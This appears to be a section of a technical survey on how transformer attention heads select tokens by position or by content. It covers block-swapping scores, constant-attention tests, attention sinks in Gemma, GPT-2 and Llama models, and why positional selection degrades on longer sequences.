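As the summing experiment illustrated, an attention map averaged over many inputs can hide the effect of content, because different heads can have the same average. Suppose every input has four tokens, including one comma, which is at position 1 in half of the inputs and at position 2 in the other half. A head that puts all its weight on the comma has average weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. So does a head that always splits its weight evenly between the first two positions. The two heads differ only in how their weights vary across inputs, with the weight at position 1 having a standard deviation of 0.5 for the comma head and 0 for the other.

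Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, measure this variation as the variance of a head's weights, meaning their mean squared deviation from their averages. They show that replacing the weights with any fixed pattern gives an expected squared error equal to this variance plus the squared distance between the pattern and the average weights. The average is therefore the best fixed pattern, and its expected squared error equals the variance.

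Low variance can also mean that the head spreads its weight thinly. For example, two heads might each attend to 1,000 tokens. Head A gives 0.0015 to each of the 500 tokens whose content it favours and 0.0005 to each of the rest, and the favoured positions change from text to text. Head B gives the previous token 0.95 in half of the texts and 0.85 in the others. Content affects A far more, but the squared deviations add up to 0.00025 for A and 0.0025 for B. Li and colleagues also tried a score based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares weights by their ratios. This score is 0.13 for A and 0.014 for B, so it correctly ranks A as more affected by content. In their own 124-million-parameter model, variance tended to be lower where attention was more even, with a rank correlation of −0.80.

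Neither score can distinguish selection by content from selection by position if the two are correlated in the data. If the comma were always at position 2, the comma head would have no variance. Separating the two requires changing the input.

### Swapping blocks of text

Urrutia and colleagues turned their definitions of positional and symbolic behaviour into two scores, which they compute as follows.

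1. Run the model and record the attention weights of the last token. Divide the sequence into blocks of neighbouring tokens and average the weights within each block.
2. Swap two blocks in the input, run the model again, and average again.
3. For the positional score, take the cosine similarity between the two blocks' weights before and after the swap, place by place. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths.
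4. For the symbolic score, reverse the "before" pair first, so that each block's old weight is compared with its weight in its new place.
5. Repeat for other swaps and average each score, counting a swap more if the two blocks had very different weights.

| Weights before | Weights after | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.1) | 1 | 0.25 |
| (0.8, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.25 | 1 |
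| (0.8, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, position and content influence the head equally, and their effects cancel out after the swap. Both scores are still 0.79, so a score of that size is not strong evidence for either kind of selection. Cosine similarity also ignores the total weight on the two tokens. If the weights fell from (0.8, 0.1) to (0.08, 0.01), the positional score would still be 1, although most of the weight had moved to other tokens.

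The weighting in step 5 strongly affects the symbolic score. Suppose a position-only head gives 0.9 of its attention to one of nine single-token blocks and divides the rest evenly. Of the 36 possible swaps, 28 exchange two blocks with equal attention, and each of these scores 1 on both measures. If all swaps counted equally, the symbolic score would be 0.78. Urrutia and colleagues weight the swaps by a softmax of the difference between the two blocks' average attention, divided by a temperature. With a temperature of 0.1, the symbolic score falls to 0.03. But if each block has ten tokens, the block averages are ten times smaller and the score rises to 0.60. Scores are therefore comparable only at the same temperature and block length.

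A swap can reveal that a head selects by content only if that content differs between blocks. Urrutia and colleagues used prompts with 256 sentences of the form "Alice likes the color Red", one per block, followed by a question about one person. A head that attends to the word "likes" would spread its attention evenly over the blocks and score 1 on both measures, even though it selects purely by content.

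### Why a head cannot be both

Uniform attention gets full marks on both scores, and the exclusion theorem, the variance bound by Urrutia and colleagues from the first section, explains why sharply focused attention should not. To write it out, let a(t, p) be the logit that token t would receive at position p. The actual logits are a(1, 1), a(2, 2) and so on. Pick two positions j and k independently at random. The theorem states that

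variance of the actual logits ≤ mean of [a(k, j) − a(j, j)]² + mean of [a(k, j) − a(k, k)]².

The positional test puts a different token at position j, and the symbolic test moves token k to a different position.

The variance of the actual logits is half the mean squared difference between a(j, j) and a(k, k). The proof splits this difference into two changes. The first replaces the token at position j with the one from position k, which gives a(k, j), and the second moves that token to position k, which gives a(k, k). The square of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squares, and this factor of two cancels the half, so the variance is at most the sum of the mean squares of the two changes.

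A head that passes both tests exactly may still give the current token more or less weight than the earlier ones, because the theorem does not cover the current token's logit.

If a head's average positional and symbolic changes are small but not both zero, the theorem guarantees nearly uniform attention only in short sequences. For example, a position-only head with a logit of 10 at one of 1,000 earlier positions and 0 at the others gives that one position 96% of its weight. Its positional change is zero, and its mean squared symbolic change is only 0.2, because most random moves don't involve that position. This is another reason to give more weight to swaps that involve a strongly attended block.

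### Exchanging keys inside the model

The definitions are based on swapping keys within a single head, while the scores are based on swapping text in the input. These swaps are equivalent in the first layer of a RoPE model. In later layers, moving text also changes the states of other tokens, including the one that supplies the query.

To test a head in isolation, one can keep the query fixed, swap the keys of two tokens before RoPE rotates them, and recompute the attention weights. In a model that adds position vectors, each key already has a positional part, which must stay in place during the swap. One can estimate this part by averaging the keys at each position over several hundred texts, provided that the same kinds of content occur at every position.

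Patching can also target a larger part of the model. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) patched the last token's whole state, using pairs of prompts for which position and content predict different answers. In one example, the first prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second states that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the last token's state from the second run into the first.

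| What the copied state carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The place of Ann's sentence, which is second | Jam |
| The name Ann | Ale |
| A direct pointer to the answer, pie | Pie |
| Nothing relevant | Tea |

This test identifies the information that later layers use, but not which head uses it. "Second" here means the second sentence, not the second token, so a positive result doesn't show that any head attends to a fixed token position. The result can also depend on the number of pairs. Earlier studies with two or three pairs found that position explained the models' answers, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that this did not hold for the middle of longer lists.

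### Replacing the attention weights with constants

If a head's attention weights never depend on content, fixing them at their average should not hurt the model's performance. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) applied this test to BERT and similar models. They replaced attention weights with their averages over a set of texts, left the rest of the model unchanged, and trained a small classifier on the model's internal states.

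If replacing a head's attention weights with fixed ones does no harm, the task doesn't need weights that vary with the input. This doesn't show that the head selects by position, because the head may be doing nothing useful. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) gives an example from a model that learned to fill in missing entries of a matrix. Early in training, when the model only copied the visible entries, forcing every head to attend evenly left the error on the missing entries at 0.2236. The paper concludes that attention was contributing almost nothing at that stage.

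The test therefore needs a comparison in which the head is removed or given a different pattern. Hassid and colleagues made such comparisons for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, changing all heads at once. At finding names in text, the model scored 0.92 with normal attention, 0.89 with average patterns and 0.57 with the heads' outputs set to zero, so the average patterns kept most of the benefit of attention. At judging whether two sentences had the same meaning, the three scores were 0.85, 0.82 and 0.80. This second task barely needs attention, so it is a poor test of how heads select tokens.

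Li and colleagues made similar comparisons in a language model by changing half of its heads midway through training. Fixing the attention weights of the lowest-variance heads at their averages raised perplexity by 2.5%, while removing the same heads raised it by 3.0%. Fixing randomly chosen heads, with the same number in each layer, raised it by 3.6%. So low variance identifies heads that can do without varying weights, but keeping their fixed patterns instead of removing the heads reduced the increase in perplexity by only about half a percentage point.

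Replacing a head's attention with a fixed pattern raises perplexity less if the model continues training afterward, because the rest of the model adapts. When Li and colleagues did this to a quarter of the heads, perplexity rose by 0.7% when the change came midway through training and by 8.2% when it came at the end. The 8.2% rise is the better measure of how much a finished model relies on attention that varies with the input.

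### Changing the positional encoding

One can also keep the tokens in place and change their positional signals. In a model with added position vectors, one can swap the vectors at positions 3 and 7. A head that finds position 3 through its vector will then attend to the token at position 7. A blunter test is to replace every position vector with the average of them all. A head that relied only on differences between the vectors would then attend evenly.

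These changes show whether a head depends on the position encoding, but not whether it selects without using content, since they would also affect a head that attends to the most recent comma. Unfamiliar vectors can also disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to position, so Gu and colleagues compared removing position vectors with removing random vectors of the same length.

For heads that use RoPE, Urrutia and colleagues treat each frequency as a separate two-dimensional head and compute both scores for it. The size of the logits also matters, because a frequency with tiny logits produces almost uniform attention and so scores high on both measures, yet it hardly affects the full head.

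A head's weights also provide a clue. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, derives a measure of how strongly a head can respond to rotary position, without running the model on any text. In four models, this measure had rank correlations of −0.55 to −0.74 with induction behaviour, in which a head finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to what followed it. However, the measure shows only what a head could do, because its actual behaviour also depends on the token states it receives.

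### Cases that mislead the tests

Several kinds of head attend to the same place in ordinary text but behave differently under the tests.

| Head | Weights across ordinary texts | When input tokens are swapped | When keys are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds position 3 through RoPE or a position vector | Constant | Stay | Stay |
| Finds position 3 through a signal from an earlier layer | Constant | Stay | Move |
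| Looks for the start token | Constant | Move if the start token moves | Move |
| Looks for a particular word | Vary | Move | Move |

The second row can arise in a causal model without positional encoding. A first-layer head can write the value 1/t into the state of the token at position t. A later head that matches the value 1/3 then always attends to position 3, whatever token is there. This head is symbolic by the definition of Urrutia and colleagues, because the value is part of the key and moves with it. But swapping the input tokens doesn't change where the head attends, because the first layer recomputes 1/t. If the two tests disagree in this way, positional information probably reached the head through earlier layers. A test that alters the positional encoding would miss such a head. The problem also occurs in models trained on real text and code. *A circuit for Python docstrings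 in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* describes a head that gets positional information from the causal mask.

Heads that attend to the start token make up 35% to 63% of all heads in the models studied in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). They pass the variance and replacement tests because the start token is always in the same place. Swapping blocks may not expose them either if the start token isn't in any of the blocks, because the scores then depend on the little weight the head gives to the rest of the text. A better test is to move the start token or put an ordinary token before it. If the head still attends to position 1, it is selecting by position.

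Test prompts often follow a template, with instructions at the beginning and a question at the end. Certain words then always occur in certain places, so a head that selects those words can appear to select by position. Shuffling individual tokens breaks the link between word and place, but earlier layers may behave strangely on the shuffled text because it is unlike the training data. Swapping whole sentences moves the content and keeps the text natural. The swapped sentences should differ in the words that the head might be selecting.

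A head can also select by position on one input and by content on another. The docstring study found a head that attends roughly to the previous token in one part of a prompt and acts as an induction head in another part of the same prompt. Changing only the question can also affect how a head selects. In the 256-sentence prompts of Urrutia and colleagues, symbolic behaviour was most common when the question concerned the first sentence, and the balance shifted gradually as the question moved to later sentences.

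Averaging scores over a set of inputs, as Urrutia and colleagues do in their 2026 paper, hides such changes. With the figures from the first table of scores, a head that is purely positional on half of the inputs and purely symbolic on the other half would average 0.63 on both the positional and symbolic scores. A plot of the scores for individual inputs would show two separate groups. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) similarly criticizes labels for heads that copy information from the prompt, because a head's score rises and falls as the model generates text.

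A finite set of tests can't prove that a head selects only by position on every input, but it can put a likely upper bound on how often the head fails to. If a head passes on all of 300 randomly chosen inputs, one can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 1% of inputs of that kind. The bound doesn't apply to other kinds of input, so a head tested only on English prose may still behave differently on code.

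## Do language models contain heads that select by position?

Gemma 7B, a language model from Google, contains heads that read the token at a fixed distance, whatever that token is. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) describes two in the first layer. In head 5 each token attends to itself, and in head 8 each token attends to the one before it. A first-layer key contains only its own token's content, so head 8 must use RoPE to find the previous token.

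The two heads also use RoPE unusually. Each Gemma head has 128 frequencies, from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000. Each frequency rotates two coordinates of the query and two of the key, and the product of the two pairs' lengths limits how much that frequency can add to a logit. Barbero and colleagues averaged these lengths over ten Shakespeare quotations. In every layer most of the length was in the slow frequencies, but heads 5 and 8 relied on the fastest ones. Fast frequencies are better at separating neighbouring tokens. Moving one token away from the best match reduces the fastest frequency's contribution to the logit by 46%, and the slowest frequency's by about five billionths.

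The learned queries and keys closely resemble the construction described earlier, in which all keys are the same and the query is rotated back by one step. The purpose of head 5 is less clear, since the residual connection already preserves each token's own state. Barbero and colleagues suggest that such heads may be a training "bug".

They also prove that a head with no positional encoding cannot learn either pattern, where learning a pattern means giving the right token nearly all the weight at every position, on every input up to some length. The proof uses an input that repeats a single token, because a model without positional encoding cannot distinguish positions in such an input. On ordinary text, a head in a later layer might still find the previous token from traces that the causal mask leaves in the tokens' states, and GPT-2 has heads that do so.

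It is also unclear how much a model needs the fastest frequencies. Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 4.86 without positional encoding, 4.46 with RoPE, and still 4.46 with the fastest quarter of RoPE's frequencies switched off. The fastest remaining frequency turns by 0.1 radians per token, so the target's neighbour gets a logit only 0.5% lower than the target's, compared with 46% lower at the original fastest frequency. The experiment doesn't show whether these models built sharp positional heads from slower frequencies and longer vectors or managed without such heads.

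### The profile of a whole model

Urrutia and colleagues used the block-swapping scores from the previous section to score all 208 heads of Gemma-2-2b-it, a smaller Gemma model trained to follow instructions. Their prompts listed 256 people and their favourite colours. They swapped nine evenly spaced sentences with one another and asked about each of the nine. Heads in early layers tended to be more positional and heads in late layers more symbolic. The two scores were negatively correlated across the model, as one would expect from the exclusion theorem.

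When each frequency was scored separately, slow frequencies behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally. The first head of layer 12 combines the two. At one of its positional frequencies, the keys all point in nearly the same direction and the queries point in different ones, as in the constructed head. But most of the length of the head's vectors is in slow frequencies, so the head as a whole scores fairly high on both measures.

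In some heads, the fastest frequencies scored high on both measures, which means attention was nearly uniform. This seems to contradict the findings on Gemma 7B, where the fastest frequencies produced the sharpest positional heads. The test's design may explain part of the difference, because the scores use the average weight on each sentence. A frequency of 1 radian per token completes a full turn in about six tokens, roughly the length of one sentence, so its peaks and troughs average out to nearly the same value in every sentence.

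The prompt also ends with an unfinished answer, such as "Alice likes the color". A previous-token head puts almost all its weight on "the", which is not in any of the swapped sentences, so its scores depend on the little weight left over. The profile therefore shows how heads look things up in a list, but gives little evidence of how many heads read at a fixed short distance.

Urrutia and colleagues repeated the analysis on four other models: Meta's Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion. They found the same link between frequency and behaviour. In all four models, symbolic behaviour predominated when the question was about the first sentence in the list. They plot these results but do not count the positional heads.

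To test whether the frequencies matter causally, they trained one-layer models with a single head and a single fixed frequency. Looking up a number by its symbol failed when the frequency was too high, and looking up a symbol by its index failed when it was too low. In the second case, most errors were on answers in the middle of the sequence. A low frequency gives the target's neighbours almost the same logit as the target, so a target in the middle, with close neighbours on both sides, gets less weight than one at either end. For 32 tokens, a frequency of half a turn over the sequence and logits between −1 and 1, the target gets an attention weight of 0.065 at the end and 0.043 in the middle.

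### Separating position from content in GPT-2

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings. This makes its first layer easy to analyse, as *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* shows. For a given query, each token's attention logit is a position term plus a content term. Softmax exponentiates this sum, so each token's weight before normalization is a position factor times a content factor. Dividing the position factors by their sum gives the head's positional pattern, which is how the head would distribute its attention if all the tokens had the same content. The split is approximate because GPT-2 rescales each vector before attention.

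Suppose the positional pattern gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their content factors are 1, 4 and 1. The products are 0.6, 1.2 and 0.1, and dividing each by their sum gives the actual attention weights, 0.32, 0.63 and 0.05. The first token has the largest positional weight, but the head attends most to the second because of its content. A head is position-only if the content factor is the same for every token.

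The first-layer heads of the smallest GPT-2 model show three kinds of positional pattern. Heads 3, 4 and 7 (counting from zero) concentrate on the last few tokens. Heads 5 and 11 spread their weight nearly uniformly, and in the other seven the weight declines slowly with distance. The patterns change little from one query to another. They also keep their shape as the query moves along the text, so a head that concentrates on the last few tokens does so everywhere.

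A head with a clear positional pattern can also select by content. Heads 1, 5 and 10 of the first layer attend to earlier copies of the current token, and the positional pattern determines how much weight each copy gets. Heads 1 and 10 favour recent copies, while head 5 gives nearly equal weight to copies anywhere in the text.

In later layers, one can estimate the pattern from the average key at each position. By this estimate, many heads in the second layer behave almost like fixed averages over the preceding text. Content makes little difference to them, but they don't pick out a particular token. The third and fourth layers have many heads with sharp local patterns. The best-known induction heads, in the sixth layer, have nearly uniform patterns, as expected of heads that search by content.

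### Previous-token heads without precise position vectors

The main previous-token heads of the smallest GPT-2 do not seem to work by comparing the learned position vectors of neighbouring tokens. Their attention patterns stay almost the same when these vectors are averaged in groups of ten, so that positions 41 to 50, for example, share one vector. The model also still copies a repeated phrase correctly, and performance begins to break down only with groups of 50 or 100. In the first two layers, the averaging makes little difference to most heads, but it affects heads 4 and 7 of the first layer, which have local patterns and no earlier layer to draw on.

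The later heads get positional information from what the causal mask leaves in each token's state. Blocking attention supports this explanation. When every fifth token cannot attend to the token before it in the first four layers, head 11 of layer 4 (counting both from zero) stops attending to the previous token from those positions, even though the position vectors are intact.

Most of the earlier previous-token heads use this trace in an indirect way:

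1. They give higher logits to later positions than to earlier ones, at least among nearby tokens. Stacked causal layers with layer normalisation can produce such a slope even without any learned weights.
2. The causal mask removes all tokens after the current one, so the current token would have the highest logit.
3. The heads give a low logit to tokens that match the current one, so the previous token comes out on top.

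The third step is the same self-avoidance that Liu's two-token model learned without positional encoding. It also explains a characteristic error, in which the head avoids the previous token as well as the current one when both are the same word. These heads therefore depend partly on content, although their attention maps on ordinary text look positional.

Head 11 of layer 4 gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens together, while a typical earlier head gives it about twice as much. Head 11 seems to combine signals that six earlier heads have already written into the tokens' states. Averaging the positional part of those states in groups of ten just before layer 2 badly damages the previous-token head in that layer, but the same change just before layer 4 barely affects head 11.

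The model uses the information this head reads, but doesn't rely on this head alone for it. In one prompt, GPT-2 had to repeat a phrase and predicted "turtle" with 99% probability. Redirecting the head's attention and doubling its output made "pirate" the most likely word, at 65%. Redirecting its attention without doubling its output had little effect, probably because the earlier heads supplied the same information.

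The averaging experiment is therefore evidence about where GPT-2 gets its positional information. It doesn't show that the heads select by recognising words. However, heads that match a trace in the key do count as symbolic under the strict definition of Urrutia and colleagues.

### How much attention can be constant?

If most heads selected by position, a model should work nearly as well with attention weights that stay the same for every input. In 2022 Hassid and colleagues tested this on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, in two sizes each, by replacing each head's weights with their averages as described in the previous section. Replacing the weights in every head lowered scores by 8% on average across six language tasks. Replacing them only in the half of the heads that depended least on the input made almost no difference.

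The average patterns were mostly positional. In about 90% of heads, at least part of the pattern consisted of tokens attending mainly to themselves or their neighbours. About 40% of heads put most of their weight on the special tokens that mark the start and end of the text. Hassid and colleagues fixed the positions of these tokens, so the averages don't show whether the heads found them by position or by content. Averages from one dataset worked almost as well on the others.

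The 8% figure overstates how well constant attention works, because models also do fairly well on several of these tasks with no attention at all. Comparing the smaller RoBERTa model with and without its heads' outputs shows how much of attention's contribution the constant weights preserve.

| Task | Normal attention | Average weights | Heads removed | Contribution kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | All |
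| Judging sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Judging grammaticality | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |

For finding names in text, the share was 91%. Constant weights do well when the useful information is usually in neighbouring words. A generic pattern in which weight falls with distance recovered more than half of attention's contribution to finding names. Constant weights do badly when the model has to relate two sentences, because the relevant words can be anywhere.

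The models that scored highest with normal attention also lost the most. Their original training task was filling in missing words, and on it the logarithm of perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5 from around 2. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity grew by a factor of 3 to 4.5. Hassid and colleagues argue that the models had become specialised in this task and so performed badly after any change to it. They cite ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task and whose log perplexity rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA started from a much worse 3.51, so it also had less performance to lose.

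All these models read text in both directions. In Li and colleagues' small text-generating model, holding the attention weights constant in a quarter of the heads after training raised perplexity noticeably, even though these were the heads whose weights varied least. Constant weights can replace many heads with a modest loss of performance, but the heads they replace worst seem to contribute much to predicting text.

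### Attention to the first token

The most common fixed pattern in models that generate text is attention to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of all attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the start token on a typical prompt. They argue that this prevents too much mixing of information between tokens. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to read still has to attend to something. The start token usually has a short value vector, so attending to it adds little to the head's output.

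One first-layer head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. The head thus needs position to find the previous token and content to recognise the apostrophe.

Researchers disagree about whether heads attend to the first token because of its position or because it is the start token. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations by swapping the start token with the token at position 16. For each of the two positions, they counted the heads that gave it more than 0.3 of their attention on average, so a head could count for both.

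| Model | First position, normal order | First position, after the swap | Position 16, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 92% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 89% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 17% | 64% |

In the two Llama models, both the place and the token attract attention. In Mistral, the token matters much more.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, conclude instead that the attention sink depends on the token rather than its position. When they moved the start token eight places to the right in Llama-3.2-1B, the head that attended to it most gave it 0.92 of its attention. But the most attention any head gave the first position was still 0.59, which is hard to explain if only the token matters. Their better evidence is that replacing the start token with an uncommon word reduced attention to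 the first position to below 0.05.

That result conflicts with *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), in which Peng, Li and colleagues removed the start token from the same model. Their averages imply that 64% of the heads in the first layer and nearly all of those in the second attend strongly to the first position when the start token is present, and that none do in either layer when it is removed. From the third layer on, 92% of heads do so with the start token and 91% without it. The two papers used different texts and sequence lengths, and Ruscio and colleagues deliberately chose uncommon words, but neither difference clearly explains such a large gap.

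In Mistral, removing the start token cut the share of such heads from 87% to 2%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to a sliding window, which hides the first token from later ones in long texts and so makes its position less useful. How often the start token comes first in training may also matter. In Barbero and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a model lost its sink almost completely without the start token if that token had always come first in training. Models trained differently formed a sink at whatever token came first.

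*Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) also varied the training data by putting a fixed token at a chosen position in every text. When that token was near the beginning, it replaced the first position as the attention sink, but when it came after about 16 other tokens, the first position remained the sink.

### How heads find the first position

RoPE seems to contribute little to the attention sink on the first token. When Kiya and colleagues gave that token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position, the sink did not weaken much in any of the five models. The sink did depend on the first token attending only to itself. When they forced the token at position 16 in Llama-3.2-3B to attend only to itself, the share of heads attending strongly to it rose from 0.1% to 74%.

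Peng and colleagues explain how a model could detect this. An average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors. If the values have length 1 and the typical dot product between two of them is 0.5, an equally weighted average of ten has a squared length of 0.55. The first token's attention output is a single value, so its squared length is 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, the length of the first layer's output falls from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 about sixty tokens later. Within two layers, the feed-forward networks turn this small difference into a very long vector that points in nearly the same direction for every input. Later heads can then use that vector to select the first token.

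The account fits the timing of the sink in other models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined three models of about a billion parameters at ten points in training and never found first-token heads in the first two layers. The account also fits an experiment in which Kiya and colleagues repeated a single token, so averaging changed nothing. In Llama-3.2-3B, the very long vectors appeared at every position. When a different token interrupted the sequence, they appeared only before it. The effect was weaker and less regular in two of the five models.

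In these models, position determines which token becomes the sink, but the later heads find that token by matching the content of its state. They resemble the head that matches the 1/t signal from an earlier layer.

GPT-2 uses its learned position vectors to find the first position. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured the attention from tokens in the second half of a text to the first position, averaged over layers 4 to 11.

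| Change | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
| First position vector replaced by the second | 0.017 |
| All position vectors removed | 0.099 |
| Constant part of every query removed | 0.251 |

The effect depends almost entirely on the first token's position vector and not at all on which token it is. The mask alone cannot produce the effect in GPT-2, because the first token still attends only to itself after its position vector is replaced.

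In GPT-2, the first feed-forward network turns the first position vector into one with a few very large coordinates. The model adds a learned constant vector to every query, and the key matrices map the large coordinates onto the direction of that constant. Every query therefore gives the first position a high logit, whatever its token. This resembles the hand-built summing head, in which a constant query matches the vectors of fixed positions, but GPT-2 selects only one position and mostly uses it as a sink for unneeded attention. Many other models have sinks but lack either the query constant or learned position vectors, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures must build sinks in different ways.

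### Why the query's position explains some of the variance

Another way to look for positional heads is to measure how much of the variance in a head's attention weights is explained by the query's position, but a high share does not show that the head selects by position. Under a causal mask, the query at position i spreads a total weight of 1 over i tokens, so the average weight is 1/i however the head selects. The query's position therefore explains the same amount of variance in every head, and the share depends only on the total variance of the head's weights.

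In a four-token sequence, the query's position explains all of the variance in attention weights for a head with uniform attention, although that head selects nothing. It explains 20% for a perfect previous-token head whose first token attends to itself, and the same 20% for a head that always puts its full weight on a single token chosen by content. With 100 tokens, the share for both selective heads falls to 3%. A high share therefore indicates even attention, and the measure cannot distinguish selection by position from selection by content.

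Ruscio and colleagues used a more careful measure on models with RoPE. They calculated how much of the variance absolute position explained beyond what the distance between query and key could explain. In the most affected head, this was 5% in Llama, 11% in Qwen and 24% in Mistral. When they removed the causal mask, only 9% to 35% of the average effect was left, so most of it came from the changing number of tokens that share the attention. The effect was concentrated in the first five query positions, where each additional token changes that number most proportionally.

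Exchanging keys while holding the query fixed, as in the previous section, avoids this problem. A previous-token head with a logit of 2 for its target and 0 for every other token gives the target a weight of 0.65 when it can attend to five tokens and 0.13 when it can attend to fifty. Its weights change with the query's position, but it selects by the same rule.

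## Does selection by position survive longer sequences?

Heads that select by position often fail on sequences longer than those in training, for three reasons. The model may have no trained vectors for the new positions. Softmax may spread the weight over so many tokens that the chosen ones get too little. Or the logits of different positions may be too close together for the head to separate them.

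### Positions without trained vectors

In a learned table of position vectors, training doesn't change the rows that no training sequence uses for the task, except through weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step. Singh and colleagues studied one-head models that copied the token a fixed distance before the end. They found that the unused vectors kept their random starting lengths without weight decay and shrank to zero with it. On sequences longer than those in training, the head kept attending to a fixed position within the training range. With weight decay, this position was near the target of the longest training sequences. For example, if those sequences have 16 tokens and the target is one place back, the head attends near the 15th token.

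Singh and colleagues tried to repair the table after training by stretching it over the longer sequence, reusing the last vector for all later positions, and rescaling the position numbers, but accuracy stayed at chance each time.

RoPE has no fixed-size table of positions, and a rule based on distance applies unchanged to longer sequences. After training on 8 to 16 tokens, the RoPE heads put their highest average weight on the correct distance at every tested length up to 48, with every random seed. But when the target was one place back, that weight shrank as sequences got longer, and accuracy fell from 1.00 at 12 tokens to 0.83 at 48.

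### More tokens share the weight

This loss of weight is called dispersion. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that dispersion is unavoidable when logits are bounded. If a query's highest and lowest logits differ by at most δ, none of the n tokens can get more than e^δ/n of the weight. With δ fixed, every weight shrinks towards zero as n grows.

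The hand-built summing head has a logit of 5 at the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. It puts 1.5% of its attention weight on the other positions in a sequence of 10 tokens, 18% in a sequence of 100 and 69% in a sequence of 1,000. Its NMSE at these lengths is 0.0003, 0.03 and 0.48.

How soon dispersion matters in a real model depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two Gemma models and found an average δ of 5.7 in the smaller and 5.8 in the larger. A token whose logit is 5.7 above all the others gets 75% of the weight among 100 tokens, but only 7% among 4,000. But the largest δ in the 7-billion-parameter model was 32.7, which could keep nearly all the weight on one token in any realistic text.

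In Singh and colleagues' RoPE heads, the attention weight on the target roughly followed 1/(α + c(L − 1)), where L is the sequence length. With the target three places back, α was 1.00 and c was 0.0096. The formula then gives a weight of 0.69 at 48 tokens and, if it holds that far, 0.09 at 1,000.

A weight of 0.09 on the target can still be enough for copying. The vocabulary had 20 symbols, so if the remaining 91% is spread evenly, each symbol gets about 4.5% by chance, and the target's symbol gets about 14% in total. In a sum, however, every stray token changes the result.

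ALiBi can avoid dispersion because its penalty grows with distance and its logits have no lower bound, but it always favours the nearest tokens. In the same copying task, its accuracy was about 0.97 for the token one place back and at most 0.13 for the token two places back. T5's scheme could select either distance, but it adds the same number to the logits of all far-off tokens, and its accuracy fell as low as 0.44.

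### Why positions become harder to tell apart

Dispersion occurs even if the gaps between logits stay the same. In a RoPE head with a single frequency, the gaps also shrink. Urrutia and colleagues proved this in 2026 for their construction in which a number sets how far back the head attends. They call the gap between the highest and second-highest logits the discrepancy.

Let θ be the angle by which RoPE turns a vector per token. A token t places from the target has the logit cos(tθ), and the target itself has the logit 1. The target's neighbour limits the gap to 1 − cos θ, so a small angle gives a small gap. A large angle doesn't solve the problem, because the rotation eventually comes back to where it began:

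1. Take the n + 1 angles 0, θ, 2θ, …, nθ and ignore full turns, so that each is a point on a circle.
2. Divide the circle into n equal arcs of 2π/n. Two of the points must fall in the same arc.
3. If these are aθ and bθ, a token b − a places from the target is rotated to within 2π/n of it.
4. Since 1 − cos x is at most x²/2, that token's logit is at most 2π²/n² below the target's.

The theorem states this limit for every target, which is slightly too strong because the rival token in step 3 may lie outside the sequence. For example, with five tokens, a target in the middle and an angle of 120°, the gap is 1.5, which exceeds the stated limit of 2π²/25, or about 0.79. The limit holds for a target at either end. For a target in the middle, the limit is up to about four times higher, but it still shrinks with the square of the length. A head that has to be able to select every position is held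 to the smaller limit.

The limit is 0.197 for n = 10 and 0.00197 for n = 100. A gap of 5 therefore requires the product of the query and key lengths to be about 25 for n = 10 and about 2,500 for n = 100. A product of 2,500 allows logits from −2,500 to 2,500, whereas the largest spread in Gemma 7B was about 33.

At n = 100, a content term that is 0.2% of the peak is already as large as the gap. Longer vectors enlarge both the content term and the gap, as in the summing head.

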